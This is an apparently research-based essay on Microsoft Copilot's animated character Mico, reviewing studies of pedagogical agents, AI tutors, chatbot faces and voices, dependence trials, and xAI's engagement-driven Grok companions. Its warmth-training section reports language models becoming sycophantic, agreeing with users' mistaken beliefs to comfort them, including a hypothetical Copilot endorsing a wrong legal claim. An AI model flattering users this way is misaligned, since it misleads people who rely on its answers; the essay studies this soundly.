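| He stops to think | Look attentive | Copilot is still listening and hasn't taken his pause for an answer |
| He says 2/5 | Frown | The answer is wrong |
| Copilot cuts the bars into sixths | Look towards the bars | Where to look, though a coloured outline would also show him |
| He reaches 5/6 | Smile and change colour | Nothing that Copilot doesn't also tell him aloud |

A smile from Mico is decoration, though a learner may enjoy it. A frown carries the most information, but it could also do the most harm, because it shows learners they are wrong before they have checked their answer. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but he was responding to a slight change in his questioner's posture when he reached the right number. A learner could use Mico the same way, by suggesting an answer, checking its face and trying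 another. In ordinary voice conversations Mico reacted while the user was still speaking, but in a Socratic lesson it would do better to look neutral until the learner has checked the answer. Microsoft hasn't published how Mico responds to mistakes.

Downes objects to the method itself. He writes that when he asks an AI something, he wants an answer and not a dialogue about his mistaken intuitions. That is reasonable for someone who needs a fact, or who already understands fractions and wants to get on with a recipe, but less so for a pupil who will have to add fractions in an exam without Copilot.

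### Herman the Bug

*The Persona Effect* (Lester, Converse and colleagues, 1997) is the study most often used to argue for characters in lessons. In it, 100 pupils, aged 12 on average, used a program called Design-A-Plant for about an hour. They chose roots, stems and leaves for a plant that had to survive in a particular environment. Their tutor, a talkative cartoon insect called Herman the Bug, flew around the screen, dived into the plant and offered advice.

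The researchers made five versions of Herman that looked and sounded the same but differed in the advice they gave. Some explained a principle, for example that small leaves catch less sunlight. Another only told pupils what to pick, such as a long stem. A "muted" version gave no advice on the problems, but it still introduced them and congratulated pupils on correct choices.

Pupils gave Herman an average of 4.5 out of 5 for how believable his advice was and 4.6 for his help when they made errors. Lester and colleagues concluded that a lifelike character, even an inexpressive one, can strongly improve how pupils perceive a lesson. They called this the persona effect.

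Every pupil in the study used a version with Herman, so the high ratings could be due to the character, the plant game or an hour away from normal lessons. Lester and colleagues recognised this and proposed a follow-up study with an "agent-less" version.

The differences between the five versions are more informative. Test scores rose most with the three versions that explained principles, and less with the muted Herman and the one that told pupils what to pick. But pupils rated the usefulness of the muted Herman's advice at 4.5, the same as for the most expressive version. Some may have counted his introductions as advice, and he did tell them what to choose for parts of the plant that made no difference. Even so, they thought highly of a tutor that taught them less, and learners could do the same with Mico.

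These results also support the way Learn Live teaches. A pupil who hears that small leaves catch less light still has to work out which leaves the plant needs, while one who hears "choose a long stem" only has to click. The evidence is fairly weak because only about 20 pupils used each version. Lester and colleagues also report that scores improved significantly overall, but their F value of 2.88 is below the roughly 3.9 needed to meet their threshold, so either the number or the conclusion must be wrong.

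### Lessons with and without a character

Other researchers did compare lessons with and without a character, and several meta-analyses have pooled their results. *How Effective are Pedagogical Agents for Learning?* (Schroeder, Adesope and Gilbert, 2013) combined 43 studies and found an average effect size of 0.19 in favour of the character. Castro-Alonso, Wong and colleagues (2021) found almost the same, about 0.20.

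An effect size gives the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.2 moves the median learner to about the 58th percentile. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 marks, the gain is three marks, which would be worth having if it were free, though few parents would notice it.

School pupils may benefit more than older students. Schroeder and colleagues found a larger effect for them, though Castro-Alonso and colleagues found no significant advantage. A newer meta-analysis, *Virtual Characters Help K–12 Students Learn and Improve Motivation* (2025), draws on what its abstract calls the most comprehensive dataset to date. In *Pedagogical agent design for K-12 education*, Zhang, Jaldi and colleagues report that what appears to be an earlier version found average effects of 0.42 on learning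 and 0.48 on motivation. An effect of 0.42 would move the median pupil to about the 66th percentile, a change a teacher would probably notice.

These averages support including a character in a lesson, but they are less helpful for deciding what it should be like. Castro-Alonso and colleagues found that two-dimensional characters had an average effect of 0.38, compared with 0.11 for three-dimensional ones. Whether a character moved, had a voice or used nonverbal communication made no clear difference, which does not support Microsoft's emphasis on Mico's movements and expressions. However, the analysis compared studies that also differed in subject, age group and quality of teaching, and these differences could hide a real benefit from movement.

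Experiments that change one feature of a character at a time avoid this problem. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 44 studies with school pupils that compared at least two versions of a character. None tested a still character against an animated one. Nearly thirty years after Herman the Bug, apparently no school experiment had tested the effect of animation, the feature that most clearly distinguishes Mico from a still picture.

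The review suggests that a non-human character, such as a blob, can teach as well as a human one. Lessons with non-human characters produced better results than lessons with no character, and the four studies that directly compared human and non-human characters had mixed results. Pupils often preferred certain characters, such as those close to their own age, but these preferences did not reliably lead to more learning.

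The character's teaching seemed to matter more than its appearance. Pupils generally did better when it explained things, gave hints or helped them plan their work, which are also good practice for human teachers. Zhang and colleagues think it is too early to conclude that appearance doesn't matter, because it may affect motivation without changing test scores. They are right to be cautious, but a company with limited time would do better to improve Learn Live's questions than Mico's expressions.

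### Effort and attention

There are two main theories of how a character affects learning, and they make opposite predictions.

According to the first, social cues such as a face, a voice or eye contact make learners respond to the software partly as they would to a person. The boy with the fractions might try harder because somebody seems to be waiting for his answer, and he might learn more by attempting one more problem before giving up.

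The second theory is based on the fact that people can attend to only a few things at once. While the boy watches Mico spin, he isn't comparing the bars. Unnecessary material can therefore reduce his learning even if he enjoys it, and the problem should be worst in hard lessons, when he has no attention to spare.

Both theories could be right. The average effect of 0.2 might combine a benefit of 0.5 from extra effort with a loss of 0.3 from distraction, though these two figures are invented for illustration. If so, a character that kept still while the learner was thinking could have an effect considerably larger than 0.2. But the average is also consistent with a small benefit and no distraction, in which case redesigning Mico's movements would achieve very little.

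Some experiments give an idea of when a character distracts. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Beege and colleagues in which pupils under a heavy mental load did better on multiple-choice questions with a neutral character, while those under a lighter load did better with an enthusiastic one. If that applies to Mico, it should look enthusiastic when the learner revises familiar material and neutral when the material is difficult. Two studies by Johnson and colleagues found that an animated character helped pupils who knew little about the subject if it directed their attention to the relevant part of the material, but didn't help pupils who already knew the subject. Mico's glance towards the bars might therefore help a beginner who follows it.

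The experiments most relevant to Copilot tested the character's voice separately from its appearance. Moreno, Mayer, Lester and colleagues (2001) gave students the same words either as speech or as on-screen text, with or without a visible tutor. One experiment used a fictional character and the other used a video of a human face. In both, students who heard the words remembered more and were better at solving new problems than those who read them. Seeing the tutor made no difference to their scores.

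On this evidence, speech is a good choice for Learn Live, but Mico adds nothing to what learners remember. In Schroeder and colleagues' meta-analysis, however, characters that used text had larger effects than characters that spoke. Moreno and colleagues' result is better evidence on this point because they changed only whether the words were spoken or written. Speech also lets learners look at a diagram while they listen, though they can't glance back at a sentence they missed.

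The meta-analyses may find a benefit from characters because the versions without a character often lack more than the drawing. If Herman gives the advice, a version without him may also lack some of the advice or the voice. The pooled effect would then include the benefit of some good teaching that a faceless tutor could have provided equally well.

The face might still be worth keeping if it motivates students over several weeks, which most experiments are too short to measure. Lester and colleagues said that their study had not examined long-term effects. In Tech & Learning's *Copilot Study and Learn Gets High Marks*, a reviewer recommended Microsoft's Study and Learn as "a really effective AI tutor" but became more bored the more he used such tools. He found that YouTube videos taught him about elementary particles faster and were more entertaining. An animated character might relieve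 that boredom or become boring too.

### AI tutors without a face

Most of the studies of animated characters used software that chose from prepared advice. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Copilot, can respond to almost anything a learner says, so the tutoring itself may now matter far more than the tutor's appearance. The main recent trials tested tutors without an animated character.

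*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey during maths lessons. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot similar to ChatGPT. A second used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and was instructed not to reveal the answer. A third had only their textbook and notes. During practice sessions, the group with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the third group, and the group with the guided tutor scored 127% higher.

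All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only their books, presumably because many had copied answers instead of working them out. Those who had used the guided tutor did about as well as the group with books. This is a strong argument for Learn Live withholding answers, but not evidence that such a tutor works better than a textbook. The guided tutor also had the correct solutions in its instructions, while the ordinary chatbot often made mistakes, so the guided group's better results were not due to the hints alone.

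A trial at Harvard had more encouraging results. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with well-taught physics classes in which students discussed and solved problems. Each of the 194 students learned one topic at home with the tutor and another in class, and half used the tutor first. Their median learning gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and they typically spent less time on it. The effect size was between 0.73 and 1.3, several times the average for characters.

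Differences between the two trials probably explain much of the gap. The Harvard researchers wrote a structured lesson for the tutor and gave it worked solutions. Their students were unusually able and took the test soon after the lesson. Each student could also go through the tutor's lesson at their own speed, while the comparison class moved at one speed for everybody.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by researchers from Google and the maths platform Eedi, reports the trial closest to Learn Live's style of teaching. In five British secondary schools, 165 pupils got help by text chat, either from human tutors or from an AI model whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. The tutors approved about 76% of the model's drafts with almost no changes and praised its Socratic questions. Pupils who had the model's help later solved 66.2% of new problems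 on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. No human checks Learn Live's questions, so its results could be worse.

These trials show that an AI tutor can work well without a face if the teaching is carefully designed, but not whether a face would have improved the results further. Reviews of the wider research don't settle this either. For example, *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?*, a meta-analysis of 52 studies, examines whether results depend on the subject, the length of the course or the AI's role in teaching, but doesn't list the presence of a character as a factor.

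No one, including Microsoft, appears to have published a trial of Learn Live. A useful trial would split participants into four groups, using either Learn Live or ordinary Copilot, each with or without Mico. All four would study the same topic and take a test a week later without AI. Comparing Learn Live with ordinary Copilot would show how much the tutoring helps, and comparing the groups with and without Mico would show how much the character helps. If Microsoft is right that tutoring suits the character, Mico should help more in Learn Live than in ordinary Copilot.

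The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual threshold for significance, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each of the two groups. For an effect of 0.2, that is 400 per group. With 20 per group, as in Lester and colleagues' study, they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 or more. A university laboratory would find it difficult to recruit hundreds of learners, but Microsoft could run the trial with a small share of its users.

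### Younger learners

Children might trust a friendly character too readily or become attached to it. This concern is more pressing for a tutor than for an office assistant because learners are often young and don't yet know enough to notice every mistake. The Associated Press noted in the Newsday report on Mico's launch that children already use chatbots for personal advice and emotional support as well as homework. A child who uses Mico for homework might also mention a problem with a friend.

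The responses of pupils in Lester and colleagues' study give some support to the concern about trust. The pupils rated the muted Herman's advice about as believable as the average for all five versions, although he gave hardly any. Their ratings of whether Herman knew more than their science teacher were among the lowest in the survey, but still averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale, slightly above the middle. A 12-year-old who thinks a cartoon insect may know more about plants than a science teacher is perhaps too trusting.

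However, learners also misjudge how well they have done with tutors that have no face. In the Turkish trial, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam but didn't think they had learned less. Those with the guided tutor thought they had done better than they had. Removing Mico from Learn Live would not prevent this overconfidence, which probably comes from how easy the work feels with help.

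Attachment is harder to judge, because it may be part of how a character helps. In *Young Children's Mathematical Learning From Intelligent Characters*, Calvert, Putnam and colleagues (2020) studied 217 children, aged about five on average, who played a maths game with a responsive on-screen character. Children who felt closer to the character answered faster and more accurately. Finding the game easy could also have made children like the character more. In one of their studies, though, children also did better on a later task with real objects when the character had a visible body.

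Zhang and colleagues similarly wonder whether designing a character helps a learner to "develop a relationship" with it. In four studies, all by the same lead author, pupils who could design their own character learned more and were more motivated. Mico's users could choose its colours, an option that might motivate pupils but also make the character harder to give up.

Results from five-year-olds playing a short game are a poor guide to the effects on teenagers who talk to Copilot every evening, and neither group of researchers was looking for harm. A tutor does have one safeguard that a companion lacks, because a lesson ends and its success can be judged by what the pupil can do alone. Microsoft could strengthen this by having Mico stick to the subject and refer pupils with personal problems to an adult. In the footnotes to its launch announcement, Microsoft set an age limit for "real talk"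 but not for Learn Live or Mico.

Researchers could test the effect on trust directly by having the tutor make occasional deliberate mistakes, such as agreeing that 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5, and comparing how many pupils object with and without Mico on the screen. They would have to correct the mistakes before the pupils left.

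## Experiments on faces, voices and warmth in AI assistants

Removing Mico could leave Copilot's users better or worse off, depending on how much the face affected them compared with the remaining cues, such as the voice and sympathetic wording. Researchers have studied these cues in other software, but apparently not in Copilot. A face has small effects, mostly on what people think of the software, while warm wording can be accompanied by worse answers.

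### Adding a face

Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007), in *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism*, reviewed 46 studies that compared software with and without a human-like figure, and pooled the results of 25 of them. Adding a face explained about 2.5% of the variance in people's results. For two groups of equal size, this corresponds to an effect size of about 0.32, somewhat more than the 0.2 that two of the meta-analyses found for animated tutors.

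The effects were larger on questionnaires and interviews than on behaviour, such as memory or task performance. Adding a figure made more difference than animating it more realistically. None of the software in these studies could talk as fluently as Copilot, so a face may add less now that the conversation seems human.

In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested whether a talking figure can change what people choose. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to one of six groups. Four groups talked aloud about sustainability with an animated figure: a beluga whale, a simulated Greta Thunberg, a simulated Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Before and afterwards, everyone chose between two products in each of four categories. The two products had the same price, but one had less packaging.

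The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot, because both had the same facts and similar instructions. People who talked with the woman chose on average 0.4 more of the low-packaging products, out of four, than people who typed to the chatbot. The chatbot's users chose no more of these products than people who had no conversation.

The effect is noticeable for a conversation that could be as short as five minutes, but participants paid nothing for their choices and did not receive the products. None of the figures changed how much of a bonus people were willing to give to a climate cause. The woman also had a voice and let people speak instead of typing, so it is unclear how much of the difference, if any, came from her face.

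Participants' opinions of a figure did not reliably predict its influence. The simulated Thunberg had the largest effect on choices compared with the chatbot, but ratings of her credibility explained almost none of that effect. A company that asked users whether they trusted a character could easily miss how much it influenced them.

The whale is the figure most like Mico, since neither looks human. It was the only one that improved people's environmental attitudes compared with no conversation, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. About half the participants returned two months later, and only the whale's group still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the group without a conversation. But the whale, unlike Mico, told a story about its own melting home, which probably moved people more than its shape did.

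Other experiments come closer to separating the face from the voice. *Future You* (2025) tested a personalised chatbot that played the user's future self, to make people feel more connected to the person they would become. It came as text, a voice or an animated figure, and all three worked better than a control condition. The gain was 0.76 with the voice, 0.74 with the figure and 0.60 with text, but the differences between them were not significant. The future self seemed slightly more vivid with the figure, but this difference was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

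In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), participants rated an AI for peer support slightly higher as a voice alone than with a virtual human. Trust averaged 7.5 out of 10 for the voice alone and 7.05 with the virtual human, while effectiveness averaged 8.15 for the voice alone and 7.2 with the virtual human. Individual ratings varied by more than these differences, so the virtual human probably didn't help much.

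Findings about virtual humans may not apply to a blob like Mico, because people expect more of a human face and may find small faults in it unsettling. *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like?* describes an experiment in which each participant talked to the same kind of AI doctor presented as a person, a cat and an object. The experiment can rank the three figures, but it had no voice-only version, so it can't show whether a cat is better than a voice alone.

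Letting users choose a chatbot's face may affect rapport more than simply giving it one. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) asked 162 American adults to chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. Some saw no picture of the chatbot, some picked one from a gallery, and some generated their own by describing it. Generating a picture improved rapport, and the picture condition explained about 4% of the variance in rapport.

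This was one of six outcomes Brandt and Wang had planned to test. If pictures affected none of them, and the outcomes were independent, there would be about an 8% chance of at least one result this strong. So the finding is promising but needs repeating. Mico's users could change its colours, but that is much less creative than inventing a character, so the result gives little reason to think a shuffle button would have the same effect.

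Brandt and Wang also tested a chatbot that adjusted its writing style to match the user's with each message. People found it less satisfying than a chatbot with a fixed style, with an effect size of 0.35, and even judged it less adaptive. Brandt and Wang suspect that the shifts made it seem inconsistent. The result is only weak evidence about Mico, which matched the user's mood with its expression instead of its wording, but it suggests that copying the user is not a reliable way to seem attentive.

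### Four weeks of talking

A voice could affect people more than a face, since they hear it even when they aren't looking at the screen. Any risk from the voice would also have remained after Microsoft removed Mico from Copilot Voice.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, run by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. They measured participants' loneliness, how much they socialised with others, problematic use of the chatbot and emotional dependence on it, which means feeling a need for the chatbot and being distressed at the prospect of losing it.

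Neither voice differed significantly from text on these outcomes. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, described voice as initially helpful against loneliness and dependence, so older accounts of the trial may still report a benefit.

With about 327 people in each of the three groups, the trial could reliably detect effect sizes of about 0.22 or more. A large effect of an engaging voice within a month is therefore unlikely. The trial could have missed a smaller effect, or one that takes longer to develop, as attachments often do.

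The amount of use was a better predictor. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. But Fang and colleagues didn't assign the amount of use at random, so heavier use could have led to the worse outcomes or resulted from them. A man whose friends have moved away may talk to a chatbot more because he is lonely, and he may become lonelier if he talks to it on evenings when he would otherwise have phoned one of them.

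A smaller study did assign use at random. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people spend ten minutes a day either texting a companion chatbot or playing word games. After 21 days, the chatbot had made no significant difference to people's social lives on average. This is mildly reassuring about light use, but the heaviest users spend far more than ten minutes a day.

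Individual participants varied around the average. Those who attributed more human traits to the chatbot also reported that it had affected their relationships more, and those who most wanted company attributed more of these traits to it. Since Mico's face encouraged people to see Copilot as human-like, it could have had more effect on lonely users than on others. However, Guingrich and Graziano's participants attributed human traits to a text-only chatbot, so removing a face would not stop people from seeing a chatbot as human-like.

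### Training a model to be warm

Social cues in an assistant's wording can affect its answers as well as its users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* by training five language models to write more warmly and then checking whether their answers were still accurate.

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rewrite each reply with more empathy, reassurance and informal language while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned the five finished models, training them further on the rewritten conversations. The smallest could run on a good home computer, and the largest was GPT-4o itself.

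Next, they gave the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions made more mistakes in all four areas. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and 4.9 points on general knowledge. The average increase across all models and tasks was 7.43 points, so a model that originally got 20 out of 100 questions wrong would now get about 27 wrong.

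The researchers then added a personal remark to each question. The gap between the warm and original versions widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model.

The researchers tested sycophancy by adding a user's wrong belief to questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate on such questions was 11 percentage points higher than the original models', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion.

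In a summary publicizing the study for the Oxford Internet Institute, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". That figure describes the worst cases, and the average increase in errors is about a quarter as large.

The worst cases resemble what people tell a voice assistant after a bad day. Suppose the woman whose manager criticised her in front of the team tells Copilot that she feels awful and is sure he broke the law. She may be wrong about the law, and if Copilot agrees just to comfort her, she could go into the office the next morning and make a legal threat she can't back up.

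Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations of the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. So the training had not simply made the models less capable. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and short replies contained more errors. After the researchers allowed for length, warmth training still added 7 points to the error rate.

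As their strongest control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and unemotional. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. If fine-tuning alone had caused the loss of accuracy, the cold models should have become less accurate too. Instructing models to be warm, without any training, also made them less accurate in some cases, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

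One suggested explanation is that models learn to link warmth with inaccuracy from people, who often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings. A model that learns to write warmly may also learn to tell white lies. Another possibility is that the people who rate replies during training prefer pleasant answers to correct ones. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right.

### Was warmth really to blame?

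Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree with this account in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations. They also added a control that Ibrahim and colleagues had not used, training one version of each model on ChatGPT's original replies with no change of tone.

The models trained on the original replies got worse too, often by as much as the warm ones. A small Llama model's score on the questions about common misconceptions fell from 0.74 to 0.65 after training on either the original or the warm replies. A DeepSeek model's general knowledge score fell from 0.49 to 0.44 after training on the warm replies and to 0.35 after training on the original ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the decline came from training the models on long, casual conversations and then testing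 them on short factual questions.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, and at least two of their three models were small. Ibrahim and colleagues used larger models for their cold training, and they note that small ones may be easier to damage. Heavy training could harm a small model so much overall that the effect of tone is hard to see. Cold rewriting may also have improved accuracy by making the replies more direct, which would have made warmth look worse than it was. To settle this, someone would have to train the same large models on warm, cold and original replies.

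Shi and colleagues' second experiment partly supports each side. They trained models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the test questions, written either in a consistently warm tone or in a tone that suited the topic, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. With the warm tone, accuracy on questions about misconceptions barely changed, but the models did worse on a test of whether they stick to what they believe when a user pressures them. The Llama model's score on that test fell from 0.50 to 0.27 with the warm tone and to 0.42 with the varied one. All three models were more honest with the varied tone than with constant warmth.

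A company can therefore probably make an assistant kind without making it much less accurate, if it is careful about when the assistant is kind. Microsoft's stated aim for Copilot is close to this, but the company hasn't published tests that would show whether it succeeded.

Current models still have trouble with this balance. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where the user either was mistaken or deserved reassurance. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Instructions to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but most of them then failed more often to give justified reassurance. The woman with the harsh manager needs both accuracy and reassurance, since it is reasonable for her to feel humiliated even if he broke no law.

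Copilot's memory may also make it more likely to agree with users, because a stored profile, unlike a face, can indicate what a user would like to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research by Jain and colleagues in which models agreed with users more when given a stored user profile or the context of earlier interactions.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), about 220 people talked to an AI that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either adapted its opinions to theirs or kept its own. People felt less resistance to the AI that adapted, which was associated with more trust in its competence. Compliments made no significant difference to resistance. Agreement increased trust mainly when the AI was neutral, and could reduce it when the AI was complimentary, apparently because the AI then seemed less genuine. If a smiling cartoon character has the same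 effect as compliments, Mico might have made users slightly more suspicious when Copilot agreed with them.

### Comfort and accessibility

Human-like cues can make people more comfortable with an assistant. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) notes that, in earlier research, users generally had a worse experience when a conversational assistant had no visual figure. That was a reason for Microsoft to try Mico, though users can have a worse experience with an assistant and still get equally good help from it.

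*Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026) compared a text assistant and a talking figure in virtual reality that both explained privacy policies. Some users found the figure more engaging and thought it would be easier for people with reading difficulties such as dyslexia, who might struggle with long written answers. A voice without a figure would solve most of that problem, although some users felt the figure's gestures helped them understand what it said.

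*Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review of chatbots and mental health, reports that a human-like design made people more satisfied with a counselling chatbot and more willing to use it again, because they felt more rapport with it. Talking to an empathetic chatbot may also improve someone's mood after others have excluded them. For a person who would otherwise have talked to nobody that evening, this benefit could matter more than a few wrong answers to trivia questions.

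The evidence on whether a face helps people open up is contradictory. The same review reports that chatbots with human-like looks and wording can encourage people to disclose more, while Brandt and Wang cite studies of counselling in which visual cues made people disclose less. Both could be true, because a face may make a chat about holiday plans more pleasant, but someone with an embarrassing medical problem may prefer not to feel watched.

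### What removing Mico could change

These results suggest that the removal changed how voice chats feel more than what users get out of them.

| Outcome | What probably matters most | Likely effect of removing Mico |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment and rapport | Several cues, including the face | Some users enjoy voice chats a little less |
| Being swayed by suggestions | A face and voice together; nobody knows the share of each | Perhaps slightly less influence |
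| Wrong answers and sycophancy | How the model writes, and possibly its memory | None, unless Microsoft also changed the model or its instructions |
| Loneliness and dependence | Possibly the amount of use | None, unless people talk to Copilot less |
| Access for people who find reading hard | The voice | Very little, if they can still use voice |

If the face affected loneliness, it most plausibly did so by changing how much people used Copilot. If Mico had lengthened a ten-minute daily conversation by 10%, removing it would free one minute a day. That is unlikely to matter to anyone, but Mico could have had a much larger effect on a few people who were especially fond of it. Microsoft could check this in its usage records.

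Removing the face could also change what people base their trust on. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review, found mixed evidence that human-like cues increase trust. But in one study it covers, warmth led to more trust than competence did when a chatbot was human-like, and the reverse was true when it was machine-like. Users of a faceless Copilot might therefore pay more attention to whether its answers are right. The effect would probably be weak, because Copilot still has a human-sounding voice and says "I".

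Removing a cue can upset people attached to it. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes research on two such changes, the companion app Replika's removal of erotic role-play and OpenAI's introduction of GPT-5. Negative reactions and demands for the old version increased after both. Mico's removal drew little visible protest, and a cartoon that nods during conversations is a much smaller loss than a romantic partner or a familiar way of talking.

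Most of these studies resemble Copilot Voice only loosely. Brandt and Wang's participants typed to their chatbot, and those who met the talking whale did so as part of an experiment, whereas Copilot's users chose to talk to it and could do so every day. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their own models to be warm, and their method may differ from the one Microsoft used to make Copilot sound supportive. None of these experiments isolated the effect of Mico's most unusual feature, its changes of expression while the user was still speaking.

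Hamada and Gu have built a tool that would make a closer test fairly easy to run. It adds an animated figure to an ordinary voice assistant, such as ChatGPT's voice mode, without altering the assistant. Researchers can randomly assign people to see no figure, a still one, or one whose mouth moves with the speech. Hamada and Gu have not yet measured how the figure affects users.

Even with this tool, a face could change the assistant's answers indirectly, because someone who sees a friendly figure may confide more and the assistant will then reply to a different message. To measure the effect of the face alone, researchers would have to play everyone the same recording. The tool's figure also responds only to the assistant's voice, so it could not reproduce Mico's reactions to the user.

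Such a test should measure more than whether people like the figure. It could use the questions from *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, in which participants read or heard answers on subjects such as medication and careers, then rated how accurate each answer was, how risky it would be to rely on it, and how likely they were to check it elsewhere. If people were less likely to check a wrong answer about their medication when Mico was on the screen, that would be a good reason to remove the face, even if they liked it.

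## Grok's companions: characters offered as the product

In July 2025, three months before Mico's launch, Elon Musk's xAI added animated characters called companions to its Grok chatbot. The first two were Ani, an anime-style woman, and Rudi, a rude red panda, according to Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'*. Companionship was the characters' whole attraction, whereas Copilot's users could ignore Mico and still have a complete assistant.

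### What the companions do

Each companion has a moving body and a voice that expresses emotion, according to Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature*. Rudi wears a hoodie and shorts, stands in a field and tells bedtime stories. Users can switch him to "Bad Rudi", who swears at them. Ani flirts while jazzy music plays.

xAI later added a male character, Valentine. Skibidi Times' *Grok AI Companion List*, a guide for users, marks Ani, Valentine and Bad Rudi as 18+. It also describes a score for how much affection Ani has for the user. At level 5, she becomes available for sexual conversation and can change into a more revealing outfit. As in a video game, the score gives people a reason to come back and something to lose if they stop. The nearest thing in Mico was the hidden paperclip, which took a few seconds of tapping to find.

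Mico was an animated face for Copilot's ordinary conversation. xAI's Ani also has an animated face, but each of xAI's companions has its own personality, so a user who switches from Ani to Bad Rudi gets insults instead of flirting.

Reports from the launch differ on who could use the companions. Engadget wrote that they were for paying subscribers, while Tom's Guide wrote that they were free in the iPhone app. The Independent's *Musk’s AI launches two animated ‘companions’* reported that any Grok user could turn them on in the settings. xAI may have widened access soon after the launch.

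It is unclear whether xAI still offers the companions in the same form in late 2026. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, listed them among Grok's features in January. xAI's more recent publicity has been about work. In September, the company, now using the name SpaceXAI, published *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026), which describes agents that keep working between conversations. The agents in its illustration have names such as Kenny and Justin and send their user short messages about slide decks and receipts. Microsoft made a similar turn towards work and also lets people name their agents.

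### Children, and time spent talking

The companions drew criticism almost immediately. The Independent reported that a group campaigning against sexual exploitation accused Ani of promoting high-risk sexual behaviour. It also reported that the characters had few safeguards against violent or explicit conversation.

Much of the concern is about age. Apple rates the Grok app as suitable from 13 and Google rates it "Teen", according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). The assessment rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" and found that it often produced sexual or violent material. It also found that Grok was poor at identifying users under 18, which the app must be able to do if an adult label on a character is to protect them. The assessment covers the whole chatbot, including its image generator, so it doesn't measure what Ani does to teenagers.

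Critics also worry that people will become dependent on a character that acts as if it loves them, but the evidence for this is thinner. The voices in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues did not significantly affect dependence, though a flirtatious animated character could well have a stronger effect.

xAI had a motive to keep people talking. According to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend conversing with Grok. The newspaper, which interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, reported that the company released the companions as part of this push and ignored internal warnings about sexual material. Suleyman had promised the opposite for Copilot, that Microsoft would not chase engagement.

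xAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the criticism of the companions. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* calls its response to safety concerns in general "dismissive".

### How popular are they?

There seem to be no reliable figures on the companions' users or revenue. The closest is an estimate from two recent xAI employees, which The Information published in June 2026. As Gruber (2026) quotes it, "well over half" of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play chats and other explicit uses. Herald Business added that people sent such requests even to Grok's coding model, apparently because it was cheaper.

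That estimate includes the companions, but they may account for little of it, since someone generating pictures may never have used Ani. Half the traffic could also come from far fewer than half the users. For example, if one user in ten made 20 explicit requests a day and the other nine made two ordinary requests each, explicit requests would be 20 out of 38, or 53%, even though 90% of users never made one.

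Big Technology published figures from the app analytics firm Apptopia showing that Grok's market share rose from 12.0% to 15.2% between December 2025 and January 2026. The companions were about six months old by then, so they are unlikely to have caused such a sudden rise. Apptopia also found that 82% of Grok's weekly users were male. Big Technology connected this with features such as the anime companion, though 77.8% of the users of Anthropic's Claude, which has no such character, were also male.

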